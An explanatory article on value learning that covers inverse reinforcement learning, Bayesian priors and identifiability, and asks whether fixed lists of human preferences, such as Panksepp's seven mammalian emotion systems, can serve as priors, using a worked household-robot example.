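# Fixed lists of human preferences as priors for value learning, and the level of detail at which preferences are specified

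## What value learning is and why it needs starting assumptions

Value learning means inferring what people want from their behaviour, statements or judgments, so that an AI system can act on it. For example, suppose a household robot serves a salty pork stew at a family dinner, and one man refuses the last portion. He may dislike the sauce, his doctor may have told him to cut down on salt, his religion may forbid pork, or he may be leaving the portion for a guest. Depending on the reason, the robot should change the sauce, use less salt, choose another meat or make more food tomorrow. The robot could ask him, but he may say only that he is not hungry, out of politeness.

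Designers turn to learning because they do not trust themselves to specify the goal by hand. Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, argues that small errors in a hand-written specification can lead to bad results, whereas machine learning is good at using data to narrow a vast space of hypotheses. He distinguishes ambitious value learning from imitation, where a system learns to copy human behaviour and can at best match the human. Ambitious value learning looks for a utility function (a scoring of outcomes) that captures what humans care about, so that a more capable system can do better for people than they could do for themselves. This inference is much harder because the system has to learn the reasons behind behaviour. For example, a robot can copy a man's refusal of stew without knowing why he refused, but it needs to know the reason to plan his meals for a year.

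According to LessWrong's reference page *Value Learning*, Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that a value learning system should work with a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability that depends on what the system has experienced so far. The system also needs probabilities to start with, before it has any experience to base them on.

### From behaviour to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of value learning that works from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function, which scores states or outcomes by how much the agent wants them, and looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. IRL starts with the behaviour and infers the reward function that best explains it. Ng and Russell (2000) gave three early algorithms for IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

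A reward function over every possible dinner would be enormous, so researchers usually give it some structure. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), treat an expert's reward as a weighted sum:

R(outcome) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a feature, a measurable property of the outcome, such as grams of salt, whether it contains pork, or whether the guest got a portion. Each w is a weight for how much the person cares about that feature relative to the others. Abbeel and Ng's method assumes the features are known and the weights are unknown, because it was designed with tasks such as driving in mind, where a designer can name what matters but finds it hard to write down how a good driver trades those things off. If the robot's designers left "contains pork" off the list of features, no choice of weights can express the religious explanation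 directly.

### The Bayesian form

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), replaced the search for a single reward function with a probability for each candidate. Bayes' theorem gives the rule:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

The term on the left is the posterior, the probability that R is the person's reward function given what the learner has seen. P(behaviour | R) is the likelihood, the probability of this behaviour if R were the person's reward function. P(R) is the prior, the probability the learner gives to R before it sees any evidence about this person. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner multiplies likelihood by prior for every candidate reward function, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from this theorem.

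The likelihood needs a model of how people turn wants into choices. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person tries to maximise reward but sometimes slips, and that good actions are exponentially more likely than bad ones. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) writes the same assumption out in full:

P(a | s, R) = exp(c·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(c·Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if he takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The sum runs over all his available actions b, and c expresses the learner's confidence in his ability to choose well. Suppose refusing the stew is worth two units more to the man than eating it. With c = 1, the formula gives refusal a probability of e²/(e² + 1), about 88%. With c = 0 he chooses at random, and with c = 3 he refuses more than 99 times in 100.

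Suppose also that the two-unit gap holds under all four explanations. Then the refusal has the same 88% probability under each, so it doesn't change the robot's probabilities. On the second evening the robot serves pork in a new sauce, without salt and with plenty for everyone, and the man refuses again. This refusal has an 88% probability under the religious explanation and 12% under each of the others. The same happens on the third evening. With invented starting probabilities, the robot updates as follows.

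| Explanation | Before any dinner | After the first refusal | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes the sauce | 70% | 70% | 53% | 19% |
| Avoids salt | 15% | 15% | 11% | 4% |
| Religion forbids pork | 5% | 5% | 28% | 74% |
| Leaves the portion for a guest | 10% | 10% | 8% | 3% |

A robot that started with a 50% probability on religion, because most families in its town keep the rule, would reach 88% after the second refusal and stop offering pork. After the same two dinners, the robot in the table would still be looking for a better sauce.

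### Why behaviour underdetermines reward

The example is easier than real cases, because it has only four candidates and one of them is right. Real candidates form a continuum. Ramachandran and Amir describe an agent that moves among four states and always takes the same action. From one state, this action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to two others with probability 0.3 each. A high reward in any one of those three states would explain the behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme case, in which a person buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples better, but a utility function that gives one point to exactly this sequence of purchases fits just as well, and it is useless for predicting what she will buy next.

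Some of the ambiguity is harmless. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) point out that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change what the agent does. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), for example, create the same incentives. A reward function that scores every state equally also fits any behaviour, since it makes every action as good as every other. Amin and Singh call both cases "representational". They use "experimental" for the kind of ambiguity in the refused stew, where the behaviour so far would be optimal under reward functions that differ in substance.

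Watching an agent for longer in the same setting does not remove experimental ambiguity. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that infinitely many reward functions yield exactly the behaviour seen in any single task, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, found that several can fit equally well even with unlimited data. Changing the setting, as the robot's second and third dinners did, does help. Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can design the agent's environments at will needs only a small number of them, logarithmic in the size of the problem, to remove the experimental ambiguity completely. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) similarly show that when agents' choices contain some randomness, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or from agents who discount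 the future at different rates, can determine the reward.

However, these proofs rely on strong assumptions. Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally for one unchanging reward function and that the learner can freely change the agent's environment. A robot can vary the sauce, but it cannot give the man a different upbringing. Even when it varies the sauce, the robot can learn from the man's choices only through the likelihood, which is itself an assumption about human rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that favoring simple hypotheses does not rule out even the hypothesis that people act against their own preferences.

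How much this matters depends on what the learned reward function is used for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a learner often doesn't need to identify a single reward function, because all the plausible ones lead to the same outcome. The robot's four explanations agree on whether to take the plate away, but they give different answers about what to cook next. The further a system moves from the situations it has observed, the more its behavior depends on the prior.

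Yet the standard priors contain almost nothing about people. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform distribution when nothing is known about the reward, Gaussian and Laplacian distributions for problems where most states have negligible reward, and a Beta distribution for problems with a few valuable goals. These priors describe the general shape of a reward function but not which things it rewards. Their only prior based on domain knowledge is for adventure games, where neighbouring states tend to have related rewards (once the player has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked). *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also uses a uniform prior, but notes that other priors could include knowledge about the particular demonstrator. A fixed list is meant to fill this gap with a finite set of preferences, needs or values that supposedly hold for all humans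 and that designers write down before learning begins.

### Preferences, desires, needs, drives and values

"Preferences", "needs" and "values" mean different things, and a list-maker has to choose among them. A preference is the simplest, an ordering of two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that even this can mean a disposition to choose one option over the other, a liking for it, or a considered judgment in its favour. A desire is a want for some outcome, such as avoiding pain, and can be a reason for acting. A need is something a person must have to live, or to live well, whether or not they want it. A drive is an internal state, such as hunger, that motivates a type of action. Values, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the term, are evaluative concepts like health, beauty or humour, used to describe a thing and judge it at once.

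One refusal can involve all five. The man may refuse the stew because he values piety and so desires to obey a religious rule, even though his hunger pushes him to eat and his body needs the protein. The robot sees only that he preferred no stew to stew. More generally, types of preference differ in how far they reflect needs and desires, according to a research brief from a Munich institute for AI ethics, IEAI (2026).

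IRL tends to blur these distinctions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that researchers use "reward" for the intrinsic desirability of a state, for a biological signal that promotes learning, and for the usefulness of a state as a step towards something else. A somewhat clearer approach is to treat each value as a feature and have the reward function add them up. A list fits this approach naturally, with one item per feature. But they see two problems with it. First, adding values up assumes that people can always trade one against another, and someone who must choose between political freedom with a risk of poverty and material security without freedom may find no rate at which to trade them. Second, values such as piety are not always properties that a system can measure from an outcome, as it could measure salt content. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, an observer has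 to estimate what the other person was trying to do and then decide whether the action served that aim.

### What alignment research means by "values"

The literature has mostly overlooked these choices. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, started with four heavily cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 in which values were a central concern. Two co-authors assessed each paper using a list of questions. Of the 94 papers, 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values, 82% use preferences as a proxy for values, and 9% use principles. About 90% nonetheless treat values as measurable, and 91% do not identify the group of people whose values the system should follow. One of the four starting papers is more explicit than most, acknowledging that its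 model was aligned with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the developers' own labellers and researchers.

The sampling pushes the figure for preferences upwards, since work that cites papers on learning from human feedback will mostly use preference data. It affects the finding on definitions less, and the annotators agreed on that finding in 75% of cases. The figure of 53% for papers that treat values as static deserves little weight because the annotators agreed on that question only 51% of the time, which is close to chance. A separate review of 172 papers, *Understanding the process of human-AI value alignment*, also concludes that researchers often use the phrase "value alignment" imprecisely.

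### Two questions about a list, and two senses of "fixed"

A written list would at least make the assumption explicit. Whether the assumption would be a good one depends on whether one list can serve for everyone and on how detailed the list is. "Food" and "pork stew in this sauce" are both things a person may want, but a list of items as general as the first is a very different claim from a list of items as specific as the second.

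The word "fixed" is also ambiguous. It can mean that all people share a preference, or that the preference does not change over time. The two often occur together. Smart and colleagues summarise the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values as claiming both that the same values occur in every culture and that an adult's values tend to stay stable. But neither implies the other. Every human needs sleep, but how much a person will give up for an extra hour of it changes when a baby arrives. Conversely, a monk may keep a vow for sixty years that binds nobody else.

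Changes in a person's values over time are a problem for the learning method whatever list it uses. In the discussion under Shah's post, one commenter objects that a person with different life experiences would end up with different values, so no set of simulated lives could reveal a single utility function. Shah replies that anyone who believes this has good reason to think the search for a true human utility function is doomed, but he suggests starting from the person as he is now, memories included. In the original form of Bayesian IRL, Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person's way of acting does not change during the observations. If the man converts between the first dinner and the third, the robot multiplies together evidence about two different reward functions. A fixed list does not require this assumption, because even if the items are the same for everyone, their weights can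 differ between people and change within one person's life.

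## What a fixed list does inside a learning method

A designer who writes a fixed list has to decide how much of the reward function to fix. A weighted list sets the items and how much each one counts. An unweighted list sets only the items, and the learner works out each person's weights. A source list names only the drives or signals from which people develop their preferences, so both the items and their weights depend on upbringing and experience.

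### What each kind of list has to get right

A weighted list supplies every f and every w in the weighted sum of features. The prior then puts all its probability on one reward function, and no observation can change it. The household robot could still learn whether the man is ill or whether the stew is too salty, but it could not learn anything more about what he wants. Its designers would need to know the rate at which people trade each item for every other. These rates would also have to be the same for everybody and stay the same when circumstances change, such as when a baby arrives.

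Weights can differ sharply even in a task as narrow as driving. In an experiment by Abbeel and Ng, one of them drove a simulated car in five styles for two minutes each, and their algorithm learned every style from the same 15 features, which recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car. In the "nice" style, the driver avoided collisions above all, and the algorithm gave collisions a weight of −0.08. In the "nasty" style, the driver hit as many cars as possible, and the weight was +0.23. Knowing only the list of features would not help a passenger choose between the two cars.

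An unweighted list leaves room for both drivers, but it has to be complete. *Data for IRL*, a research summary on what can make IRL fail, describes an agent that walks to one corner of a room for a key and then to another corner to open a chest. If the data include no feature for holding the key, a standard IRL algorithm infers some reward along the route, because it has no other way to explain the detour. Abbeel and Ng show that their algorithm's performance falls short roughly in proportion to the largest reward that the features fail to capture, so small omissions do limited damage. Leaving religion off the list would be a large omission for a devout man.

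Some lists fall between weighted and unweighted, because the designers know whether each item is good or bad but not how much it matters. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) treats learning with such a list as a game between the learner and an imaginary opponent. The learner chooses how to act, and the opponent chooses the weights that make the learner's behavior look worst compared with the human expert's. The opponent can't choose negative weights, so a learner that does better than the expert on every item does better overall, whatever the true weights are.

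Syed and Schapire tested their algorithm on a driving simulator with three features, which encoded that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad. One "expert" drove slowly and tried to crash, with 2.23 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm copied this driver, including the collisions. Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove at medium speed and hit nothing, and it did the same when it had no expert to learn from.

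A signed list of human preferences could give a robot the same sort of caution before it meets anyone. But each sign holds only when other things are equal, so the list has to include those other things too. Suppose the list marks food, rest and comfort as good and leaves out religious duty. To the robot, a man who is fasting then looks like the driver who tried to crash, and it will plan to feed him. Syed and Schapire advise designers who are unsure of a sign to include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature turns the algorithm back into one that copies the expert.

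A source list needs no entry for pork or piety, because the learner derives such preferences from a person's history. In symbols, with h for a possible life history:

P(R) = Σ P(R | sources, h) × P(h)

The first factor is the hard one because it requires a working account of how an infant who feels hunger, fear and a need for company becomes an adult who keeps a dietary law. A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an online post about how many dimensions human motivation has, explains why a short list of sources does not make this easier. Even if the brain's built-in reward signals are fairly simple, what a mind learns from them also depends on its experience, which is complex. Designers could therefore be right about every source and still have little idea what a given adult wants.

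### A prior with no list

Sezener went to the opposite extreme in *Inferring human values for safe AGI design* (2015), arguing that human values are too complex to formalise easily by hand. As Kaj Sotala describes it on his blog *xuenay*, the design models the human as an agent who acts to maximise a sum of rewards, and the learner searches for the program that generates those rewards. It uses Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives some weight to every possible program and halves that weight with each extra bit of length, so a program ten bits longer than another starts out about a thousand times less likely.

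This prior cannot omit an item, because it gives some probability to every reward function that a computer could calculate, including one that forbids pork. One drawback is that nobody can compute the resulting equation, though Sotala thinks computable approximations may be possible. Another is that the prior contains no information about human beings. A program that rewards standing still is far shorter than one that rewards what a person cares about, so it starts with a much higher probability, and the learner needs evidence to overcome the difference.

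Sotala checks the design against eight criteria for a model of human values and finds several gaps. The design treats the reward function as a black box that never changes, and a single total reward has no obvious place for inner conflict, such as that of an addict who wants a drug and wants not to want it. He also doesn't see how the design would extend old values to new cases. American law once gave landowners unlimited rights to the space above their land, until the aeroplane made it necessary to decide who owned the sky. To predict that most owners would accept a height limit, a learner would need some idea of why people care about owning land. A list with several items helps with part of this, because it can represent a man whose hunger and piety conflict, and its weights can change as he ages.

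### What a list saves, and what it costs when it is wrong

A small example shows how much a list helps. Suppose exactly one of 100 candidate preferences explains a person's behaviour, and each observation doubles the odds of that candidate against all the others combined. The learner stops when it gives the true candidate a probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1.

With a uniform prior, the true candidate starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Those odds must grow by a factor of 19 × 99 = 1,881. Ten doublings give 1,024 and eleven give 2,048, so the learner needs 11 observations. Now suppose the designers list 10 of the candidates and give them 95% of the prior between them, leaving 5% for the other 90.

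| Prior | True candidate starts at | Observations to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1% | 11 |
| List has 95%, truth is listed | 9.5% | 8 |
| List has 95%, truth is not listed | 0.06% | 16 |
| List has 100%, truth is not listed | 0 | never |

A correct list saves three observations and a wrong one requires five extra, so using a list reduces the average number needed if it is correct more than five times in eight. Sarma and Hay, who propose a list based on the emotional systems of mammals, claim that learning takes fewer examples with an informed prior. The example supports their claim, but the saving occurs only once and matters most when evidence is scarce.

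The number of observations also understates the damage from a wrong list. After eight observations, a learner whose list contains the truth is ready to act. If the truth is unlisted, the learner assigns it a probability of only 12% at that point and still assigns about 83% to the ten listed candidates, assuming the evidence counts equally against all the rivals. With a uniform prior, it would already assign 72% to the truth.

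Even a designer who trusts the list gains little by giving it more than 95% of the probability. At 99%, the learner still needs eight observations when the truth is listed, and 18 when it is not. Even if the 90 unlisted candidates share a probability of one in a million, the learner will find an unlisted truth after 31 observations. If they have zero probability, the learner will never find it, because doubling zero always gives zero.

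A prior is misspecified if it gives the truth no probability, or far too little. If we remove religion from the robot's list of explanations for the refused stew, the remaining probabilities become 74% for the sauce, 16% for salt and 11% for the guest. The man's refusals at the second and third dinners each have a 12% probability under every remaining explanation, so by Bayes' theorem they don't change these numbers. Even if he refused pork in a hundred different sauces, the robot could still be 74% sure that the sauce was the problem.

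The robot cannot detect that something is wrong, but its designers could, because five such refusals in a row have a probability of about one in 40,000 under every explanation on the list. Bayes' theorem only compares the explanations with each other, so somebody has to check separately whether any of them predicts the behaviour well. Without that check, a wrong list produces confident errors. Mindermann and Armstrong warn in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that a misspecified model of human reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

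The obvious remedy is to reserve some probability for unlisted preferences. This is easy with 100 named candidates but much harder in practice, because a learner cannot update a hypothesis it cannot represent. A universal prior like Sezener's could in principle be combined with a list to cover the unlisted preferences, if someone found a usable approximation of it.

### How many demonstrations a learner needs

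In the 100-candidate example, the learner picks one preference out of many. With an unweighted list, all the items may matter at once, and the learner has to balance them. The question then is whether a list of ten items is much easier to learn from than a list of a thousand.

Abbeel and Ng give a formula that bears on this. Their algorithm adds up how much of each feature the expert collects over a demonstration, counting later steps for less, and looks for a way of acting that collects the same totals. If the totals match closely, the learner earns nearly as much reward as the expert under any weights, so it never has to find the true ones. Their theorem guarantees success if the number of demonstrations m satisfies:

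m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k / δ)

Here k is the number of features, ε is how far the learner's total reward may fall short of the expert's, and δ is the probability that the method fails. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. A γ of 0.9 corresponds to looking about 10 steps ahead, and 0.99 to about 100.

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* puts numbers into this formula, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

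| Features | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 million | 120 million |
| 1,000 | 212 million | 21.2 billion |

Going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies the number of demonstrations by about 177. The post concludes that people's values can be learned only because evolution confined human motivation to a few narrow channels. It says we would be doomed if learning took "at least 20 billion samples". The author claims to be confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

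The numbers do not support the conclusion. Abbeel and Ng prove that this many demonstrations suffice, as the post's footnote acknowledges, but not that a learner needs so many. In their experiments it needed far fewer. In one, which used a grid divided into 64 regions with one feature per region and a discount factor of 0.99, the algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, while the formula gives about a billion for the post's values of ε and δ.

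The post also describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance, but in the theorem ε is an absolute amount of total reward. With γ = 0.99 the total can reach 100, so ε = 0.1 requires accuracy to one part in a thousand. Allowing a shortfall of 10% of the largest possible total would reduce the figure of 21.2 billion to 2.1 million, and the figure for ten features to about 12,000. The ratio between the long and short lists would still be 177.

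Syed and Schapire's analysis undermines the ratio too. Their condition is:

m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² × ln(2k / δ)

where ε′ is at most a third of ε. The number of features now appears only inside the logarithm. With the post's settings and γ = 0.99, ten features require about 108 million demonstrations and a thousand require about 191 million, an increase of 1.8 times. The difference comes from how the proofs treat errors. Abbeel and Ng control the combined error across all features, so each feature needs a more accurate estimate as the list grows. Syed and Schapire need only keep the largest single error small, because the weights sum to one and small errors therefore cannot pile up. They believe that the same analysis applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, and cite a personal communication from Abbeel.

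The length of the list still matters. Both results concern performing as well as the expert in the setting where the expert gave the demonstrations, which is closer to imitation than to ambitious value learning. A robot planning the man's meals somewhere new needs his weights, and more weights take more information to learn. To place each weight on a scale of 128 levels, a learner needs at least seven yes-or-no answers per weight, or 70 for ten items and 7,000 for a thousand. So the post is probably right that fewer dimensions help, though going from dozens to thousands multiplies the number of answers by about a hundred, nowhere near billions. In the grid experiment, the algorithm also needed fewer demonstrations when Abbeel and Ng told it in advance which regions carried any reward. An accurate unweighted list would help a learner in the same way.

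The larger difficulty is that the formula assumes the learner can already measure all k features in every situation, and it leaves out the work of finding them. The post cites studies in which a few dimensions capture much of what reward models have learned about preferences, but a commenter objects that having few dimensions does not make the description short. A language model may have a single internal direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. The direction works only because the rest of the model already encodes information about elephants. The post's author replies that each dimension may take a long description, though not an arbitrarily long one. "Fairness" on a fixed list therefore counts as one item in the formula, however much information a robot needs to recognise it at a dinner table.

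The post proposes a test of its main claim. If human values have about ten dimensions, a model trained on people's choices between pairs of options should improve quickly at first and then level off after roughly 150 comparisons. That result would be some evidence about the number of dimensions, but weaker evidence about the work of defining them.

### Planner and reward

All of this assumes that the learner knows how wants turn into actions. Mindermann and Armstrong drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R paired with a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the behaviour, so any pair that produces the same behaviour fits equally well.

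For the man who refuses pork, one such pair is a religious reward function with a competent planner. In another, he loves pork more than anything and always picks the option he likes least. This pair reverses both the reward and the planner, and the two reversals cancel out. In a third, he wants nothing and acts out of habit. In a fourth, his only reward is for doing whatever he does, and he pursues it competently.

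More data cannot separate these pairs. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the pairs still produce the same behaviour. This problem differs from the one Amin and Singh solve by changing the environment, because their proof assumes that the agent is optimal. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Whatever the robot then does for the man, it cannot rule out a reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

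Scientists normally prefer the simplest of the hypotheses that fit. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a thing, the idea behind Solomonoff's prior. Two short instructions can turn a program for any planner and reward that fit, including the true pair, into a program for the man of pure habit. The first runs the planner on the reward to obtain the behaviour, and the second builds the habit pair from that behaviour. The shortest program for the habit pair is therefore never much longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits. Reversing a pair adds little more than two minus signs to its program. These results hold for any programming language in which such operations are short, and Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this includes any reasonable language.

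They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the true pair is more complex than these degenerate ones. A description of a real human planner would have to include the strength of each bias. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments of what counts as rational also vary between cultures, between people and within one person. The true pair is therefore probably complicated, but this does not quite establish that some rival is simpler, because human behaviour is also complicated and the true pair might be the simplest way to generate it. The result about the reversed pair does not depend on the conjecture.

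Sezener's design rules out the reversed pair, which the universal prior could not do alone, by assuming that the human acts to maximise reward. That assumption fixes the planner, but it means the learner must treat mistakes as preferences. If a man takes the long way home because he has never heard of the shortcut, as in an example from *Data for IRL*, the learner may conclude that he enjoys something along the way.

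### Whether a list supplies the missing assumption

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which observation alone cannot provide. In *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong later defined these as anything that distinguishes between pairs of planners and reward functions that fit the same behaviour. A prior on reward functions can qualify, so a fixed list is at least the right kind of assumption.

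An unweighted list doesn't rule out the reversed pair. If the learner is free to choose the weights, it can make them all negative, and the candidates again include the man who hates food, rest and company and is hopeless at avoiding them. A list that fixes the sign of each weight excludes him. It also excludes the man who wants nothing, provided that the weights must have a nonzero sum.

A list of ten broad items excludes the man whose only reward is for doing what he does, because no mixture of food, rest and company amounts to "whatever I happen to do". But Abbeel and Ng point out that a weighted sum can express any reward function if it has a separate feature for every action in every situation. That includes his. So a list rules out fewer absurd explanations as it becomes more detailed, even if every item on it has the right sign.

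Even a signed list doesn't separate a person's weights from his biases. Suppose two men each eat a salty stew that gives them 3 units of pleasure tonight and harms their health later. The first plans perfectly, and the harm matters to him 2.5 units' worth. The harm matters 5 units' worth to the second, but he gives future harm half the attention he thinks it deserves, so he also counts it as 2.5 when he decides. Both men have the same items on their lists with the same signs, and both eat the stew. A robot should keep serving it to the first man, but the second would be 2 units better off without it.

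To tell them apart, the learner needs assumptions about planning as well as a list. Watching choices in which the harm comes sooner helps only if the learner assumes that he neglects the future in the same way each time. *Data for IRL* suggests building psychological models of human decisions into the learner and using values learned from other people as a prior for a new person. Mindermann and Armstrong note that people often agree about each other's wants and lapses, and infer that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. A fixed list could record some of those shared assumptions, but how much people share is uncertain. In a 1984 study that Mindermann and Armstrong cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

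The same problem applies to the sources of the list. In Mindermann and Armstrong's terms, filling in a questionnaire is another action by a planner with a reward function. A psychologist who treats an answer as a statement of what someone values has already assumed that the person understands the question, knows what they value and is not trying to look good.

Evidence from inside the agent is more useful. Armstrong's post describes a procedure that scans an agent's code for one component that scores histories and another that uses those scores to choose actions. If it finds them, it reports the first as the reward function. The procedure can be short even when the reward function is very long. It would not find such a tidy division in a human brain, so Armstrong hopes for a more complicated version that includes assumptions about how humans in particular work. A source list based on neuroscience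 would be one such set of assumptions.

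## Lists drawn from emotion systems and evolution

One such list comes from research on the emotions of mammals. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) divide human values into three parts: mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. The learner would start with the mammalian values, then watch people and refine its model of what they want. Sarma and Hay imagine a system that starts this way, analyses all of human literature and cinema, and gradually comes to reflect the finer points of human society.

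Sarma and Hay give the example of a domestic robot that correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious and cooks it. A mammalian prior would help, because a learner that expects people to form attachments could notice that the children stroke the dog and look for it when it is missing. It would still have to learn from the family's behaviour which animals they love and which they eat, and Sarma and Hay point out that on a farm the same animal may be both.

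The proposal mixes two uses of the list. The first is as a set of assumptions about what people want, and only this use is a prior for value learning. The second is as the AI system's own motivation, as when Sarma and Hay describe desirable behaviour as "mammalian values merged with AI cognition". A robot will predict a man better if it expects him to get angry when someone threatens him, but it is a hazard if it gets angry itself.

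### The seven systems

Sarma and Hay take their mammalian values from the seven emotional systems described in *The Archaeology of Mind* (2012), by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven. They summarise the systems roughly as follows.

| System | What it does | Main brain regions |
|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Drives exploration and the search for food or shelter, and enables the other six | Dopamine pathways linked to the ventral tegmental area and nucleus accumbens |
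| RAGE | Directs attack at a specific threat | Medial amygdala, medial hypothalamus, periaqueductal gray |
| FEAR | Causes freezing at first, then flight | Central amygdala, anterior and medial hypothalamus, dorsal periaqueductal gray |
| LUST | Drives courtship and reproduction | Anterior and ventromedial hypothalamus |
| CARE | Produces tenderness towards offspring and other loved ones | Ventromedial hypothalamus, oxytocin system |
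| PANIC/GRIEF | Causes distress at separation, which pushes animals back towards each other | Periaqueductal gray, ventral septal area, anterior cingulate |
| PLAY | Produces mock fights in which young animals take turns at dominance | Less certain, but includes midline regions of the thalamus |

Most of these regions lie below the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has expanded greatly in humans. The capitalized names are Panksepp's, and in *Neurologizing the Psychology of Affects* (2007) he explains that each refers to a brain system that may be necessary for an emotion but does not account for everything people call by that name.

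Panksepp's seven emotional systems do not include hunger. He puts hunger, thirst, salt appetite, fatigue and the need for warmth in a separate class of bodily feelings, and disgust, pain and the pleasures of taste in a class of sensory ones. He thinks that genes strongly shape the bodily feelings too, but Sarma and Hay adopt only the emotional class. SEEKING may explain why a man goes to the kitchen, but nothing in the table explains why he wants food, or why he might want less salt. A designer who treated the seven systems as a complete list would leave out some of the least controversial human wants. Adding the other two classes would fix this but make the list much longer.

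### The evidence for them

Panksepp relies most on experiments that stimulate the brain with electrodes. An electric current contains no information about how to behave, yet at certain sites deep in the brain it triggers an organised pattern of behaviour, such as an attack. Researchers can evoke rage from essentially the same regions in rats, cats and primates. They test whether an animal likes or dislikes the stimulation by letting it switch the current on or off, or by stimulating it while it is in a particular place and seeing whether it later returns there or stays away. Human patients have reported sudden sadness, panic or amusement, depending on which deep site the surgeon stimulated.

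Drugs provide evidence that the systems are distinct. Benzodiazepines, a class of tranquilliser, reduce an animal's fear but have little effect on its distress at separation, and very low doses of opioids do the reverse. If a single system produced both feelings, a drug that calmed it should relieve both. Panksepp sees a parallel in people, since the early drugs that worked for general anxiety did not stop panic attacks, while imipramine stopped panic attacks but did little for general anxiety.

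The emotion systems do not seem to depend on the cortex. Young rats play almost normally even if experimenters removed their neocortex soon after birth, and Panksepp cites reports of people born without most of the higher brain who still appear joyful.

The surgery shows that a rat can play without a cortex, but it doesn't show what the rat feels. The drug results separate fear from separation distress, but they don't show that there are seven systems rather than five or twelve, and Panksepp himself writes of "at least seven".

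### Barrett's reply

Panksepp was answering the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who had argued that anger, sadness and fear are not natural kinds, meaning categories that exist whether or not anyone perceives them. Barrett, Lindquist and colleagues replied in *Of Mice and Men* (2007) that the seven systems are hypotheses, and objected to each. They argued that nobody had worked out a circuit for PLAY, and that the behaviours under RAGE were too varied to form one category. PANIC, SEEKING and FEAR had identifiable circuits, but the behaviours might not be emotional. CARE and LUST also had circuits, but nobody had shown that they produced distinct feelings.

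Barrett and her co-authors also dispute the electrode evidence. In a 1978 experiment, Halgren and colleagues stimulated the temporal lobes of 36 patients 3,495 times. Only 267 stimulations, about 8%, produced any mental response, and 35, or 1%, produced a report of anger, fear, tension or nervousness. Stimulating the same site produced different experiences in different patients, and the type of experience depended more on the patient's personality than on where the electrode was. Responses vary in animals too. In one experiment, stimulating the hypothalamus made rats eat, but evidently not by making them hungry. A rat that ate food pellets during stimulation ignored the same pellets ground into a mash, which a hungry rat would eat. When the researchers took the pellets away, some animals drank or gnawed wood instead, and kept doing so after the pellets came back.

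The rat experiments are more damaging to Panksepp's case than Halgren's results. Halgren's patients had electrodes in the temporal lobe, including the amygdala, which Panksepp says is not a prime site for evoking feelings. Panksepp's main human evidence comes from the midbrain and the region above it. But if stimulating the hypothalamus can make a rat eat without making it hungry, stimulating a site for rage may make it attack without making it angry. The drug results are harder to explain this way, since variable effects from electrodes would not cause two drugs to relieve two different kinds of distress.

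Barrett also points to differences between species. The human cortex sends many more direct connections to the brainstem and spinal cord than a rat's does, so even a circuit that both species share may work differently in people. And she denies that a circuit for a behaviour is a circuit for an emotion. A rat that freezes at a tone may be afraid, surprised or simply alert. People often feel afraid without freezing, and Barrett and colleagues estimate that a definition based on freezing would miss 95% of human fear.

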